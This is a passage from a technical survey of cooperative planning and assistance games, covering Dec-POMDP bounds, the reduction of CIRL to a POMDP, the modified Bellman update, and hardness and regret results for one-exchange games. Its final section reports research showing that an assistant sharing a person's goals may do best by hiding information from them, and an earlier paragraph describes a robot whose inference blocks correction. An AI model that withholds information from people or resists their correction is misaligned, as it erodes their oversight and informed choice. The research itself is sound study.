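Sinha and colleagues used at most four memory states per agent. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, their score rose from −123 with one memory state to 120 with two and 152 with four. On box pushing, agents with one memory state, which react only to their latest observation, already scored 2,229. Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers need benchmarks that require more memory and benchmarks with more states.

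A solver designed to get within a small error of the optimum can also miss it by more than that error. At horizon 20 on Dec-Tiger, FB-HSVI's published value is 28.75. Peralez and colleagues later found a plan worth 30.37, and Sinha and colleagues found one worth 31.58 that uses three memory states. The best known value is therefore only a lower bound on the optimum until someone proves a matching upper bound.

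### Measuring the gap

Comparing a heuristic plan with a controller who sees the whole state is one of several ways to find out how much the plan could be losing. Each gives the agents extra information, and the value of the resulting easier problem is an upper bound on the original optimum. There are three common choices, from cheapest to tightest:

- **Reveal the state at every step.** This gives the MDP bound, which can be nearly useless when information is scarce. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 100 it is 2,000, because agents who see the tiger earn 20 every time.
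- **Pool the observations.** This gives the same POMDP as free communication. For Dec-Tiger at horizon 10, Al-Husseini and colleagues report a pooled value of 60.51, four times the true optimum of 15.18. For firefighting at horizon 5 the pooled value is −6.98, very close to the optimum of −7.07.
- **Reveal the state only occasionally.** The agents keep their separate observations for a few steps, then learn the state, and so on. Koops and colleagues use estimates of this kind in an A* search for upper bounds. More steps between revelations usually give a tighter bound but need more memory, and with five steps their search often exceeded 16 GB within 300 seconds.

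Any upper bound on the value of the pooled problem is also an upper bound for the team, so the user doesn't have to solve the pooled problem exactly. Standard POMDP solvers such as SARSOP compute such a bound while they search for a policy. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) improves SARSOP's starting bounds, so the solver runs faster and ends with a smaller gap between its upper and lower bounds. An A* search that runs out of time also gives a usable upper bound, because the highest score still on its list can't be lower than the optimum.

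The user then calculates the plan's value, exactly or by simulation, and subtracts it from the bound. For box pushing at horizon 100, the best plan found has a value of 2,433.5 and the bound is 2,453.4, so the plan is at most 19.9 points below optimal, or 0.8% of the bound. With the MDP bound of 2,628.1, the user could have concluded only that the loss was at most 7.4%. For Dec-Tiger, the gap is 35.5 points, about 17% of the bound. That gap may come partly from a suboptimal plan and partly from a loose bound, and only a better plan or a tighter bound can show how much each contributes.

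A small gap also depends on both agents following the plan. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, if one agent follows its part of the optimal plan and waits for three matching sounds, while its partner opens a door on a majority of two, the team averages 2.36, less than half of the optimal 4.80.

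## Reducing an assistance game with one hidden goal to a single-agent problem

Exact solvers for general Dec-POMDPs run out of time or memory within about ten steps, even when the world has only two states. An assistance game in which only the goal is hidden has more structure, which lets a planner replace the two agents with one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates such a game with a person and a robot who prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits. The team gets a reward of 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise.

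### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, P, {Θ, R}, P₀, β⟩. In the kitchen, a state in S records how much of each ingredient is ready, each party's actions (Aᴴ and Aᴿ) are preparing one of the three ingredients or waiting, and the goals in Θ are sandwich and soup. P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the transition probabilities, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the shared reward, and β is the discount factor. Both parties know P₀(s, θ), the starting distribution over states and goals.

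The human and the robot act simultaneously at each step. The human's policy πᴴ chooses an action based on θ and the history of states and actions, while the robot's policy πᴿ uses only the history. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σₜ βᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ).

The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, and the robot's policy can't use the rewards as evidence. The robot can therefore learn about the goal only from what the human does. The human has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, whenever doing so raises the shared reward, although the definition requires neither.

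### From two agents to one

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that every game of this kind has an equivalent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same. The proof uses the coordinator from the common-information method of Nayyar and colleagues, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. **Find the private information.** Both parties see all states and actions, so the shared memory contains everything except θ.
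2. **Write down the prescriptions.** The robot has no private information, so the coordinator simply gives it an action aᴿ. The human gets a rule δ that assigns an action to every goal, such as "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich".
3. **Check that (s, θ) works as a hidden state.** Once the coordinator has chosen δ and aᴿ, the human does δ(θ). The reward is R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ), the next state follows from P(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ), and θ stays the same. Earlier events make no difference, so this is a POMDP. The coordinator's observation is the new state and the human's action.
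4. **Translate the policies in both directions.** Given a pair of policies and a history h, the coordinator can choose the rule δ(θ) = πᴴ(h, θ) and the action πᴿ(h). Given a coordinator's policy, the human and the robot can each work out its choices, as in the general method, and the human then looks up the true goal in the rule. All actions stay the same in either direction, and so do the rewards.

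The kitchen example, with 27 combinations of ingredients and two recipes, would have 54 hidden states at every step. The example of the poorly lit room had over four million after ten glances, because both parties' private observations accumulated.

This puts the problem in PSPACE if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The planner can explore the shared histories one branch at a time, as it does for a POMDP. At each point it has to try every rule δ, and there may be exponentially many, but it only needs to store the current one, which is a list of |Θ| actions.

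### Why the robot's belief is enough

An optimal POMDP policy needs only the current belief. The coordinator sees the world state s, so the only uncertain part of its belief is a distribution b over goals. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so b is also the robot's belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on s and b, and the human's only on s, b and the goal θ. The human knows the goal but still has to track the robot's belief, because the robot's actions depend on it.

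If the rule is δ and the human does aᴴ, the robot drops every goal to which δ assigns a different action and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. As in the two-step room, what the robot learns from an action depends on the whole rule. It can infer from bread that the goal is the sandwich only if the rule assigns a different action to soup.

This can make it worthwhile for the human to choose an action that earns less but reveals more about the goal. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

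Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, those are worth 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. In the optimal pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would have no reason to make both unless θ was exactly 0.5.

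Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, in which the robot inferred the reward as if the human were demonstrating without regard to the robot. They measured regret, the value the robot lost by not knowing the true reward. With three reward features, average regret was 11.3 after ordinary expert demonstrations and 0.2 after demonstrations chosen to inform the robot. With ten features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3, respectively.

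### Why the best pair does not settle what to build

Like the movers who turn a table in different directions, two cooks who each follow an optimal plan can still fail. Suppose the cooks have two steps and the robot starts with meat. These two conventions both guarantee the right meal:

| | Bread means sandwich | Bread means soup |
|---|---|---|
| Human's first action for a sandwich | Bread | Wait |
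| Human's first action for soup | Tomatoes | Bread |
| Robot's second action after bread | Bread | Tomatoes |
| Robot's second action after the other signal | Tomatoes | Bread |

In each case the human's second action supplies whatever is still missing. But if the human uses bread to signal soup and the robot takes it to signal a sandwich, the robot responds with more bread, and there is no time left to make the soup.

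The two conventions have the same value in the coordinator's POMDP, so solving it gives no basis for choosing between them or for predicting which one a particular person would use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction assumes someone can program both parties, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the computed pair of policies might still help train people to be better teachers, and they leave open how two independent parties could arrive at compatible policies.

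### The number of rules

The reduction keeps the hidden state small but gives the coordinator many more actions. Each action consists of a rule for the human and an action for the robot. There are |Aᴴ| choices for each goal, so the total is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

In the kitchen, with four actions each and two recipes, the reduced problem has 4² × 4 = 64 actions. With three actions each and six goals, it has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187, although the robot has only three, and each additional goal triples the total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the larger action space could leave the reduced problem very challenging, and Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid that larger space.

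### Computing the human's action from the robot's plan

Value iteration for a POMDP builds policy trees backwards from the last step, like the dynamic programming used for Dec-POMDPs. Each tree is called a conditional plan and written σ = (aᴿ, v). The robot takes action aᴿ now, and if the human does aᴴ, it continues with the shorter plan v(aᴴ). For each plan, the planner stores a value α_σ(s, θ) for every state s and goal θ. If the robot's belief over goals is b, the plan's expected value in state s is Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ).

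Malik and colleagues noticed that these stored values are enough to work out what the human should do. The human knows both s and θ, so they face no uncertainty about the hidden state. If the robot follows σ, the future value of doing aᴴ is

Q(s, θ, aᴴ, σ) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ).

The planner has already calculated everything on the right-hand side, because v(aᴴ) is one of the shorter plans. It can therefore choose the human's best action while it evaluates σ. This gives the modified Bellman update, written here for rewards that depend only on the state and the goal:

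α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + β · max_aᴴ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ).

The maximum replaces the search over rules, so the planner chooses only among the robot's |Aᴿ| actions and the plans that follow them. With six goals and three actions each for the human and the robot, the planner has 3 options instead of 2,187.

The update never discards an optimal action. Once σ is fixed, the team's expected value is a sum with one term for each goal, and the human's action when the goal is soup affects only the soup term. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each goal, and the planner can find each of these actions separately. With six goals and three actions, it makes 18 evaluations per state instead of comparing 729 rules.

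This works because the planner fixes the robot's reactions before it chooses the human's actions. If it chose the human's rule first and let the robot react to the resulting belief, changing the action for soup could also change what the robot infers when the human wants a sandwich, so the planner would have to consider the whole rule at once. The planner still finds the best combination of rule and reactions because it evaluates every potentially optimal σ.

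In the two-step kitchen without discounting, one possible robot plan is "make meat, then make tomatoes if the human made tomatoes, and bread otherwise". If the goal is soup, the human should make tomatoes first, because after any other action the robot adds bread when the team still needs two tomatoes. If the goal is a sandwich, the human can either make bread or wait. The plan is worth 1 for either goal. A robot that always made meat and then tomatoes would earn 1 for soup and 0 for a sandwich, or 0.5 on average. The planner computes these values by trying four actions for each of the two goals, without listing the 16 rules.

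The update can also handle people who make mistakes. The planner averages over the human's actions instead of taking the maximum, using any model that gives the actions' probabilities as a function of the Q values. For example, a model might make better actions more likely but not certain. However, the Q values are calculated from the robot's future plan, so even this imperfect human responds to how the robot will react, which someone who has never worked with the robot may not know.

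### Results in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues compared exact value iteration using the standard and the modified update. With two ingredients, each party had three actions, including waiting. They varied the number of recipes:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
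| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes, even though it reduces the number of actions by a factor of only 27. The saving compounds because the plans for each step combine plans for the next step. For two steps, the coordinator has 81⁴ plans before pruning, about 43 million, whereas the robot alone has 81.

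Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds.

In some of the solutions, the human teaches the robot the goal. In the example with a sandwich and soup, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, which no sandwich needs, and a human who wants a sandwich waits. Someone working alone would never choose to wait, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. Malik and colleagues explain that making an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. That depends on the convention, since a robot that expected tomatoes from a human who wants soup could infer the sandwich just as easily from bread.

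They also tried a robot that assumed the human acted like someone working alone. Its human partner did act that way, choosing at random among equally good ingredients. With three ingredients, this team made the wrong meal up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes, while the optimal pair always made the right one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the way a robot interprets actions can even prevent the person from correcting it. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block for shape A has to go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot at first gives A a probability of 25% and assumes that someone who wants B chooses between the two positions at random. A block at the side then raises the probability of A only to 40%, and a block on top rules out A, so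 the robot builds B in both cases and the person has no way to get A. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A.

There is only slight evidence that people teach the way these solutions require. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with both kinds of robot in two-step tasks. The researchers told them which robot was designed to treat their actions as teaching. The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the one designed for teaching did significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred it. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and note that people might find it harder to teach over a longer task.

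### What remains hard

Finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, and assistance games are no easier. To see why, suppose the robot and a coin take turns setting the variables of a logical formula while the human watches. The hidden goal is one clause of the formula, drawn at random. The human can end the game by announcing that the latest variable has made this clause true. The team gains 1 if the announcement is correct and loses 1 if it is not. Until then, the robot knows only that the human has made no announcement, so it has to choose values that work for every clause that could still be the goal. The team can average 1 only if the robot has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

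Value iteration is difficult here because the number of conditional plans grows rapidly with their length. A plan needs a continuation for every action the human might take, so N shorter plans lead to |Aᴿ| · N^|Aᴴ| longer ones. If the human and the assistant have three actions each, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two, 1,594,323 for three, and about 10^19 for four. The modified update removes the number of goals from this count but leaves the number of human actions in the exponent, so with four actions each there are still over four trillion three-step plans.

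*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact optimization is intractable unless RP = NP, even when the human acts once and the robot responds once. The robot then has |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| ways to assign a response to each possible human action.

A planner can also round the robot's beliefs to a grid instead of listing plans. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* explains that for POMDPs in general, a sufficiently fine grid is exponentially large. Here the robot is uncertain only about the goal, so the grid is small if there are few goals. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two goals, about 97 million for six and over 4 trillion for ten. The planner needs a separate grid for every world state.

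Malik and colleagues also built their update into two approximate POMDP solvers. One of them, point-based value iteration, keeps only the plans that are best at selected beliefs. With five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0 when given an hour, while the modified one reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. Its error is at most (R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − β)², where ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.95, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.00025, so the bound helps little in practice.

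POMCP, the other solver, estimates the value of actions by simulating many continuations. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.43 with the standard update and 0.63 with the modified one. One of the problems Malik and colleagues solved had about 10^10 states.

Eight years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over the robot's beliefs as intractable at run time. They therefore study games in which a single human action can reveal the goal, and prove that one round of best responses is enough to find an optimal pair of policies in these games. The human responds to a robot that doesn't expect teaching, and the robot then responds to that human.

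### What the human has to know

The modified update depends on the human knowing everything the robot knows. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage et al., 2024) extends this idea to teams of any size whose agents form a chain, where each sees everything the agent below it sees and does. In a line of self-driving vehicles, for example, each could pass all its information to the vehicle behind. The planner can then choose for one agent at a time, starting with the least informed, without losing any value. This exponentially reduces the computation needed for each planning step, though the agents' histories still grow with the horizon.

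In an assistance game with one hidden goal, the person knows everything the robot knows, plus the goal. If the robot can also observe something the person can't, such as the contents of a cupboard, neither knows everything the other does. The problem is then as hard as a general two-agent Dec-POMDP, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that it is NEXP-hard.

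## What efficient methods can guarantee when each task takes one exchange

An assistance game is easiest to analyse when each goal lasts for a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study such a game. In each round, the human learns a new goal θ and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the goal. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Even in this game, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable value unless P = NP, but efficient methods can guarantee that much.

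Suppose a person on a ladder needs one of six tools, numbered 1 to 6, each equally likely. The room is too noisy for speech, but the person can ring a bell once or twice. A robot on the floor has three boxes and can hand up one of them. The large box holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, the odd box holds 1, 3 and 5, and the even box holds 2, 4 and 6. The team earns 1 if that box contains the right tool and 0 otherwise.

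The robot's policy assigns a box to each signal, and the person then picks whichever signal brings the right tool. A greedy planner starts with the box that serves the most goals, which is the large one. Either of the others then adds only one more tool:

| Boxes the robot uses | Tools the team can deliver | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large and odd | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5/6 |
| Large and even | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5/6 |
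| Odd and even | All six | 1 |

The best plan leaves out the box that looks most useful on its own. This plan is easy to find with three boxes, but it can be very hard to find with many boxes and signals.

### The reduction from maximum coverage

The ladder problem is a small case of maximum coverage, in which one has to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game:

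- The human has k signals, none of which affects the reward.
- The assistant has one action for each set.
- Each element is a goal, and all goals are equally likely.
- The reward is 1 if the assistant's set contains the goal, and 0 otherwise.

The best value in the game equals the largest share of elements that k sets can cover. It is at least this large because the team can choose any k sets and give each its own signal. For every goal the chosen sets cover, the human sends the signal of a set that contains it, and the team earns 1.

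The value can't be larger, because an assistant that always responds to a signal in the same way uses at most k sets. If none of them contains the goal, the team earns 0 whatever the human does. Randomizing doesn't help, because given any human policy, a planner can quickly calculate each response's expected reward after each signal and keep the best one. The resulting deterministic assistant policy earns at least as much as the randomized one.

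A method that guaranteed some fraction of the best value in every assistance game would therefore guarantee the same fraction for maximum coverage. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, is NP-hard for maximum coverage. His proof shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover noticeably more than 63%. So an efficient planner can't always distinguish an assistance game in which the team can succeed every time from one in which even the best pair of policies fails more than a third of the time.

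The greedy planner reaches this limit. Feige includes the standard argument. At each step, one of the optimal k sets must contain at least 1/k of what those sets cover and the planner has not yet covered. The greedy pick adds at least that much, so it closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimal coverage, and after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. The guarantee is 75% for two signals, 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows. On the ladder, greedy choice achieved 83%, which is above its guarantee.

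### The plans that the modified Bellman update leaves

This hardness result is compatible with the speed of Malik and colleagues' modified Bellman update, which removes the search over human policies. On the ladder, the person has 2⁶ = 64 policies and the robot has 3² = 9, which makes 576 pairs. The person's best reply to each robot policy is easy to calculate, so the planner has to compare only the 9 robot policies.

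In general, with M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, M_A^M_H assistant policies remain. With twenty signals and twenty boxes, that is about 10²⁶ policies. Unless P = NP, the NP-hardness result rules out any efficient method that always finds a plan worth more than 63% of the best.

If there are few signals, a planner can try every combination of boxes. With 1,000 boxes, two signals give only about 500,000 combinations, but ten signals give about 2.6 × 10²³. Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, argued that no method for beating 63% can be much faster than this exhaustive search. His argument assumes the gap exponential time hypothesis, which states that no 2^o(n)-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with n variables from formulas that are far from satisfiable. The 3-SAT algorithms of October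 2026 decide satisfiability exactly in 2^o(n) time, so they can also make this easier distinction. The hypothesis is therefore false, and his lower bound is no longer supported. Feige's result needs only P ≠ NP and still holds.

### How the hard cases depend on scarce signals

The hard games all have too few signals. If the person on the ladder could ring up to six times, each tool could have its own signal, and the robot would only need to find a box containing that tool. Three signals would also be enough, because the person could use one for each box. In general, the problem becomes trivial if the human has at least as many free signals as there are goals, or as many as the assistant has actions.

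A signal is free if sending it doesn't reduce the reward. Having many actions doesn't by itself make a game easier. Adding a thousand human actions that ruin the task would leave a hard game just as hard, because nobody would use them as signals. A real person's actions often fall between free signals and actions that ruin the task, like making an extra staple to show a preference for staples.

Having few signals also makes the problem hard when the two sides want different things. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) cites a proof that it is NP-hard even to approximate the sender's best result to within a constant factor when the sender has only a limited number of signals with which to influence another's decision.

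Messages are not scarce in this way for an assistant that accepts typed text. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lower-case letters, more than enough to give every box its own name. The reduction is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to plan for such an assistant. But having many messages helps only if the person can put the goal into words and the assistant understands them as intended. In the kitchen game, Malik and colleagues did not let the human state the recipe because people find it hard to specify what they want.

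### Why 63% is achievable

Greedy choice works on the ladder because of diminishing returns. If the robot has no boxes in use, adding the odd box serves three tools. If it already uses the large box, adding the odd box serves only one more. A function f that assigns values to sets is submodular if this always holds. For any set S, any smaller set S′ inside it and any new item x,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≤ f(S′ ∪ {x}) − f(S′).

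Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the value of an assistant policy has this property in every game with one exchange, including games in which the human's actions affect the reward. They write the policy as a set of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the assistant's response to it. When the goal is θ, the human chooses the pair with the highest reward, so the policy's value is

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ) over the pairs (a_H, a_A) in S.

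A new pair matters only if it beats the best one already available, and the more pairs there are, the less it can add.

The planner must also choose exactly one response for each human action, and with this constraint plain greedy choice can fall below 63%. Suppose one human action lets the assistant serve either of two goals, while another works only for the first goal. A greedy planner might use the flexible action for the first goal. The second goal then gets nothing, and the team earns half of what it could.

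A method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023) avoids this problem. The planner first gives a weight to each pair of a human action and a response, with the weights for each human action adding up to 1. If all rewards are 0 or 1, a goal's relaxed value is the total weight of the pairs that serve it, capped at 1. The best weights are easy to find because this relaxed problem is concave, which means that any local maximum is also a global maximum. The planner then draws one response for each human action at random, using the weights as probabilities.

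On the ladder, the planner might give the odd and even boxes a weight of 1/2 each after both signals. Every tool then has a total weight of 1, so the relaxed value is perfect. But if the planner draws the two boxes independently, it picks the same box twice half the time, so each tool is missing with probability 1/4 and the team averages 75%. With k signals and a weight of 1/k on each, a goal is missed with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is always below 1/e, and this gives the 63% guarantee. Rewards between 0 and 1 can be divided into steps that a policy either reaches or doesn't, and the same argument applies to each step.

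### Regret over many rounds

So far, a planner has known how often each goal occurs and chosen both policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also want the human and the assistant to learn separately as they work together. The goals can come in any sequence that is fixed before the first round. Unlike the robot in the original assistance game, the assistant sees the reward after each exchange, but it can't tell what another response would have earned. The human knows the goal and can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned.

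They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the team with the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds, their guarantee concerns the quantity

(1 − 1/e) · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ (reward earned in round t),

where the maximum is over all pairs of policies. Suppose each tool comes up 1,000 times in 6,000 rounds. The best pair earns 6,000, and 63.2% of that is about 3,793. A team that earned 3,000 would have a regret of 793. One that used the large and odd boxes throughout would earn 5,000, and its regret would be negative.

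If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in polynomial time and keep regret to the order of T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two parties agree on a code in advance, regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

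No learner can do better than √T in general. Even if the human has only one possible action, the assistant may have to find out which of two goals is slightly more common. A difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² rounds to detect, and the assistant loses some reward in the meantime.

The factor 1 − 1/e (about 63%) can't be improved either, unless RP = NP. Suppose an efficient learner could approach a higher fraction in every game. We could then run it on a hard coverage problem with random goals, calculate the value of every pair of policies it tried, and answer "yes" if any pair was worth more than 63% by a clear margin. This test would never give a wrong "yes", and it would have a constant chance of answering "yes" when k sets can cover everything, so RP would equal NP.

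These guarantees describe growth rates and can be weak over the lifetime of a real assistant. The main term of the first bound is M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4) · T^(3/4), multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. Even if both were 1, the bound for the ladder would take about nine million rounds to fall below 0.1 per round. With ten actions on each side, it would take 10¹² rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster.

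### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

The human and the assistant have to choose matching policies without anyone directing both. The solution starts with a central algorithm that chooses a pair of policies before each round, based only on past goals. The human, who has seen those goals, can run the algorithm alone and follow the human's policy in each pair. The assistant has to learn its policy from rewards because it hasn't seen the goals.

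This can fail if the human changes policy too often. Suppose one ring has meant "odd" for a while and the robot has learned to respond with the odd box. If the central algorithm then swaps the meanings of the signals, the robot will hand up the wrong box until it has relearned both responses. If the meanings changed every round, the robot could never learn them.

The team's regret is therefore at most the sum of the central algorithm's regret, the assistant's tracking regret, and a small term for the unlikely event that the central algorithm switches more often than expected. Tracking regret compares the assistant with a benchmark that may change its policy a certain number of times, instead of with one fixed policy.

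To keep switches rare, the human uses an optimization method that usually keeps its previous weights. The human also reuses the same random numbers each time they turn the weights into a definite policy, because new random numbers could change the policy between rounds even if the weights stayed the same.

The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. When it hears one ring, it consults the learner for one ring and uses the reward to update only that learner. Each learner keeps giving some weight to every response, so it can recover quickly when a response it has favoured stops working. The assistant doesn't need to know the possible goals or the reward function.

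If switches divide the run into p periods, tracking regret is of order M_H · √(M_A · T · p · log(M_A T)). The central algorithm switches about √T times, ignoring smaller factors, so p is also about √T and regret grows with T roughly as √(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

### A code agreed in advance

The slow part of this process is relearning after each switch. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by having the human announce the new policy. Before play, the human and the assistant agree on a random string of human actions that means "new policy follows", and on a code that represents every assistant policy as a string of actions.

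For a million rounds on the ladder, the opening string would be 40 signals long. The chance of it appearing by accident during normal work is less than one in a million. Identifying the new policy would take four more signals, since there are nine possibilities. Announcing 1,000 switches would therefore take 44,000 rounds. For comparison, the bound on what the robot could lose by relearning each time is about 423,000 if its constant is 1.

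These results assume that the human follows an algorithm, and the 63% guarantee holds only if they do. Real people wouldn't ring a bell 44 times to announce a new convention when they needed a hammer. The assistant's side is more general. If a person's habits rarely change and don't depend on what the assistant does, the assistant will learn to respond to those habits almost as well as possible. But the result may be far from the best pair. For example, if a person always rings once, the robot will learn to hand up the large box every time, which is right four times out of six.

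### Goals that depend on earlier rounds

The guarantees also require that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the human and assistant do. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing all earlier rounds, no learner can keep regret low.

Suppose the assistant has to name one of three goals, and the human has two signals. The adversary knows how likely the human and the assistant are to use each policy, but not how their next random choices will turn out. If the team gets the first goal right more than half the time, the assistant must respond to one of the signals with the first goal more than half the time. The same applies to the second goal, which needs the other signal. If both hold, the assistant names the third goal less than half the time after either signal. So the adversary can always pick a goal that the team gets right at most half the time.

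The rarest goal came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight to ignore it would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. The team falls short of this by at least 1/6 per round, however long it plays.

This calculation compares the team with the full value of the best pair. When there is one fewer signal than goals, it shows that the team falls below 63% of that value with five goals, since 63.2% of 4/5 is slightly more than 1/2, and the gap widens as the number of goals grows. It doesn't show this for three or four goals.

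The adversary succeeds because the human and the assistant randomize independently. If they shared random numbers that the adversary couldn't see, they could use them to pick the same one of the three goals to neglect each time, and get any given goal right two-thirds of the time.

An adaptive adversary also defeats a single learner that may switch actions only rarely. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) proves this with two actions. The adversary penalizes whichever action the learner used last, so the learner loses a point whenever it doesn't switch. With 1,000 switches in a million rounds, it loses about 999,000 points, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most about 500,000.

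People's goals often depend on earlier rounds, even though people are not adversaries. Someone who has just received a hammer may want nails next. The positive guarantee doesn't cover such a case, though the impossibility proof doesn't imply that an assistant must do badly in it.

### Longer tasks and assistants with their own information

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave two extensions open. One is a long task under a single goal, such as preparing a meal. Treating the whole task as one exchange would not solve this, because the assistant would have to wait for the last step before responding, and the human would have too many possible sequences of actions. With four actions at each of ten steps, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million.

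The other extension gives the assistant private information of its own. The argument from diminishing returns can then fail. Suppose one ring always earns 0.6, and the robot's response to two rings depends on which of two equally likely things it sees. If that response is perfect in one case and useless in the other, two rings earn only 0.5 on average, so the person rings once and the first perfect response gains the team nothing. If the robot then acquires a perfect response for the other case too, two rings earn 1, a gain of 0.4 over ringing once. The second perfect response adds more than the first, so the value of the robot's policy is no longer submodular.

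## Assistance when each side sees what the other does not

An assistant that reads files, runs code or searches the web sees things the person does not, so the reduction to a single-agent problem no longer applies. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues) shows that in this situation, an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly may do best by hiding information from that person.

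### The game and its complexity

A partially observable assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, P, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, β⟩. It adds two things to an assistance game with one hidden goal. These are the sets of observations Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ that the human and the assistant can make, and the function O, which gives the probability of each pair of observations after each step.

These games are equivalent to two-agent Dec-POMDPs, and the translation is short in both directions:

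- To turn an assistance game into a Dec-POMDP, treat θ as a part of the state that only the human observes.
- To turn a Dec-POMDP into an assistance game, call one agent the human and the other the assistant, and let Θ contain a single θ. The human's knowledge of θ then gives them no advantage.

The second translation proves that assistance games are NEXP-hard. It turns the tiling game into an assistance game in which the assistant knows the goal from the start and each party sees only its own cell. The worst case is therefore just as hard when the assistant knows exactly what the person wants. Small games are still easy to solve by hand, and they are enough to show how an optimal assistant might behave.

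### Hiding information to convey information

An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing the state.

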